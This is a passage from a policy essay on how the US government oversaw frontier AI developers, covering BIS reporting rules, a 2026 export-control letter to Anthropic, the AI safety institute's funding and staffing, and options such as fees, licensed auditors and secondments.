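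But the Commerce Department could also try export control law. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the requirement about two and a half weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

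The letter probably relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

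Biden's officials had the same law, so the department might have been able to block a model in 2024. That power is open to challenge, though, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog disputes whether giving customers access to a model counts as an export. Even under a block, a company that could verify its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

The episode is an example of legal power without convincing analysis behind it. At a hearing in July, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether his bureau had done its own analysis. He replied that assessing models was the institute's job. BIS had the power to act but was relying on the institute, which had a budget of about $10 million, for the analysis.

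The institute had tested the model days before it went offline, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. But the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Anthropic said the weaknesses that worried the government were minor and common to other models. The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

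A better-funded institute might have produced stronger evidence, but officials could still have ignored it. Publishing test results would have put some pressure on officials and companies without requiring a new law, but Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. Funding limited the institute's ability to tell whether a model was dangerous more than it limited the government's response, which depended more on law and politics.

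### Reports that nobody reads promptly

A duty to report can change a company's behavior before anyone reads the report. An employee has to collect the test results, find out who can copy the weights, and sign the answers. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so the company's lawyers would probably check the answers even if BIS did not. The Defense Production Act also lets the government require companies to keep records, which investigators could use after an accident.

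According to the Federal Register, BIS's proposed rule would have required a company that no longer met the reporting thresholds to file seven more quarterly statements that nothing had changed. These reports would have continued for almost two years, even if the company had stopped training large models.

This is a good objection to the claim that unread reports are useless. But the order encouraged testing less than it might have, because the interim rules covered only results that companies already had.

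Companies may also take less care once they learn that nobody asks difficult questions. Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained its models because METR questioned its first answer. Without expert readers, a reporting duty can still produce records, but it is less likely to produce that kind of correction. Nobody has published a comparison of developers' testing before and after BIS's survey, so the size of either effect is unknown.

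### A handful of good analysts

BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, so it did not need a large department. Suppose it had hired five specialists in machine learning, computer security and biology, at $400,000 a year each. They would have cost $2.0 million, about 1% of BIS's budget. Each would have had about 1,800 working hours a year, and 15 companies would have filed 60 reports:

$$\frac{5\times 1{,}800}{60}=150\ \text{hours per report}$$

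That is more than twice the 60 hours that the staff BIS requested could have spent on each filing, and nearly enough for a light test of each model if companies gave access. The institute already had people who could have helped. Transformer says the institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

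The objection refutes any claim that BIS needed tens of millions of dollars to use the reports, but not the claim that it lacked the right people. BIS requested trade analysts and an unspecified set of contractors, and Congress funded neither. A team of five would also have been fragile, since one resignation could have left it without a biologist. The shortage is harder to excuse because it would have been cheap to fix.

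### Help from the NSA and the nuclear laboratories

Other parts of the government had experts that BIS and the institute lacked. Biden's executive order, as published by the White House, required developers to report to "the Federal Government", so BIS was not necessarily meant to be the only agency reading the reports. Biden also told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI could help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and has long experience with classified information about nuclear weapons.

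The Energy Department had a funding problem too. It was required to carry out its plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. For fiscal 2025, Biden requested $37 million for the department's nuclear security agency to assess how people might misuse AI, according to the Center for AI Policy.

BIS could probably have shown the reports to these experts, but it had no procedure for doing so. Its rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Confidential information*, make survey answers confidential but let the head of BIS disclose them if secrecy would harm the national defense.

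The October 2024 memo improved cooperation, but mostly on testing. It directed agencies to send their own test results to the institute within 30 days, but had no comparable provision for developers' reports. Within 120 days, the NSA was to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills and the Energy Department was to seek a similar capability for nuclear risks. Both deadlines fell in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

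These agencies did contribute in the meantime. NSA specialists helped interpret the hacking tests of OpenAI's o1, and ten national laboratories joined the institute's taskforce. In June 2026 Trump gave the NSA a much larger role. The NSA now helps design the classified hacking tests, and its director decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the voluntary system.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The system also focuses on hacking, so it does less to address biological and chemical risks.

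The government as a whole was therefore better equipped than the Commerce Department's budget suggests. This weakens the argument that underfunding limited oversight, particularly for hacking and nuclear weapons. But BIS still needed someone who could recognize a worrying answer and knew which laboratory to call.

### Slow starts and slow hiring

Agencies often get a new duty first and staff for it later. Brookings, a think tank, describes most of Biden's order as telling agencies to build up their AI expertise. By that standard, a small team in 2024 was normal. Larger budgets were also a real possibility. Senate appropriators had agreed to fund NIST's whole request for fiscal 2025, according to Robusto, although the House proposal would have left the agency $83.5 million short.

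This explains the first year well, but not the third. In 2026 Congress still let NIST spend no more than $10 million on the institute. The institute also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. Transformer therefore estimates the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The loan reduces Britain's funding advantage from about eightfold to sixfold, but it is a poor way to fund permanent jobs.

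The agencies would also have needed time to turn more money into staff. A 2023 Government Accountability Office report found that NIST was struggling to attract specialists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*. The reasons included low pay, competition for technical talent, a gender-imbalanced culture and the loss of knowledge when employees left. BIS also had jobs it could not fill when Biden signed the order.

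Egan and colleagues reported that the best-paid job in NIST's fiscal 2025 request for AI testing offered about $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team in November 2025. They also reported that NIST may have committed only about $6 million to the institute in fiscal 2024, below the $10 million limit. Slow hiring or cuts elsewhere in NIST's budget could explain the shortfall.

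Security clearances can add months to hiring. If Congress had approved all the money on 1 October 2024, and recruitment had taken three months and clearances another six, the new staff would have been ready in July 2025, more than five months after Trump revoked the order. Contractors who already had clearances could have started sooner, and much of the reading would not have required a clearance. But even with generous funding, the government would have had little time to improve its use of reports under this order.

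The table compares the limits in 2024, assuming that the order had stayed in force.

| Task | Main obstacle | Would more money have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports every quarter | BIS had not finished its rule | Probably not |
| Reading reports and questioning companies | Too few specialists | Yes |
| Inspecting a company's records | Too few specialists | Yes, but slowly |
| Testing a model before release | The company's consent and the time it allowed | Only in part |
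| Stopping a release | Doubtful legal power | No |

The power to demand answers was not secure either. The Defense Production Act needs regular renewal, and Congress let its main provisions expire on 30 September 2025. It had not renewed them a month later, according to Egan and colleagues. Even with plenty of analysts, BIS could for a time have had no clear right to send out the questionnaire.

### People who opposed a larger federal role

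Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed creating any new AI bureaucracy. He gave his reasons in July 2024 in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that large companies were exaggerating theoretical dangers and placing former employees in government to write rules that would protect the companies from smaller competitors. He also argued that consultants and contractors would get rich and that innovation would move to China.

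The committee nonetheless approved by voice vote a bill to establish the institute in law, MeriTalk reported. Cruz also opposed a bill from John Thune, a fellow Republican, that would have given NIST an oversight role, according to Government Technology. But he accepted that some AI risks, such as cybersecurity flaws, might justify narrow laws.

Cruz had some reason to worry about the companies' influence. OpenAI supported NIST's 2025 request and later asked policymakers for more money for the institute, according to ABC News. But underfunding the institute is a poor remedy, because an office with few experts of its own depends more on companies' tests and on people who recently worked for them. His point that nobody had seen serious harm from AI was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because AI models have since broken into real computer systems.

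Critics of the reporting duty said that Biden had stretched a national defense law into peacetime regulation without an urgent need. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, examined how a president could lawfully use the act for AI. If a court had agreed with the critics, BIS would have lost the reports no matter how many analysts it had. BIS probably meant to answer this objection by focusing on whether the defense industry could rely on these models.

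Some skeptics of larger budgets want agencies to use their powers better first. At the July 2026 hearing, Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. BIS has in fact sometimes left existing powers unused.

### Fees and donations

Congress could charge developers fees for oversight, as the Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies since 1992. To cover the $59.2 million that Egan and colleagues proposed, 15 companies would each have to pay about $3.9 million a year. If only five companies paid, each would owe about $11.8 million. These are small sums for companies that can afford to train frontier models.

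Charging AI companies fees would make the institute less dependent on annual spending decisions, though Congress would first have to let it keep the money. But the institute would then depend on the companies it evaluates. If five companies paid, one company's withdrawal could remove a fifth of the budget, and managers might hesitate to delay a model from a company that was threatening to leave. A compulsory fee, set by a formula and owed whatever the test results, would reduce this risk. A voluntary fee for each test would increase it, because companies could choose a more lenient examiner or decline to be tested.

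The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a foundation that could raise private money for NIST. A similar foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. NIST's foundation could pay for fellowships and fast tests of new models without waiting for Congress to appropriate money.

Donors can have their own interests, however. Critics accused the National Football League of trying to influence who would receive money it had donated for research on brain injuries. The federation suggests that donors should have no say over projects and not be anonymous. Even with those rules, donations would be an uncertain way to pay for tests the government needs every year.

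### Outside evaluators

The government could also leave much of the testing to organizations it approves. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would have the institute license and oversee private auditors, according to Transformer. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could reject its recommendations. This would ease the shortage of government testers and give the institute something closer to a regulator's role.

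AI companies would choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in accounting, and an auditor that found too many faults might lose the client. The institute would therefore need people who could repeat some of the audits and withdraw a license from a careless auditor. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill requiring NIST to write guidance for outside evaluators, as Transformer reported, but no one can tell from guidance whether an auditor did the work properly.

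Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Egan and colleagues counted 44 of these centers in November 2025. Their agreements restrict outside work, which avoids the conflict over payment because the centers would not rely on developers for income. The centers can also handle sensitive government information and often pay more flexibly than an agency can.

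The Federation of American Scientists admits that adding such a center between developers and agencies would take extra time and money. The extra time matters when the government may have a model for only 30 days before release. Egan and colleagues want these centers to add to the government's own expertise, not replace it. Someone inside government has to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

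### Secondments and higher pay

Borrowing staff is faster than training them. Universities and national laboratories could lend experts for a year or two, and a NIST foundation could pay for fellowships. Employees of AI companies would know the most about how developers train and test models. They would also bring the worst conflicts of interest, since they might examine a former employer's model or plan to return to the company. Barring them from work on that company's models would help, but there are so few leading developers that this could exclude them from much of the work.

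Hiring from companies can also cause political trouble. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director within days, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The people best able to judge a frontier model may therefore be hard to appoint if the president distrusts their last employer.

Higher pay would address recruitment more directly and leave staff working only for the government. Britain has hired strong researchers for less than AI companies pay, so the institute may not have to match OpenAI. But better pay without a larger budget would mean a smaller team. For example, $10 million would pay for 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, but only 25 at $400,000. For the institute to raise pay and also hire more people, Congress would need to raise both the budget and the House bill's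 cap on technical experts.
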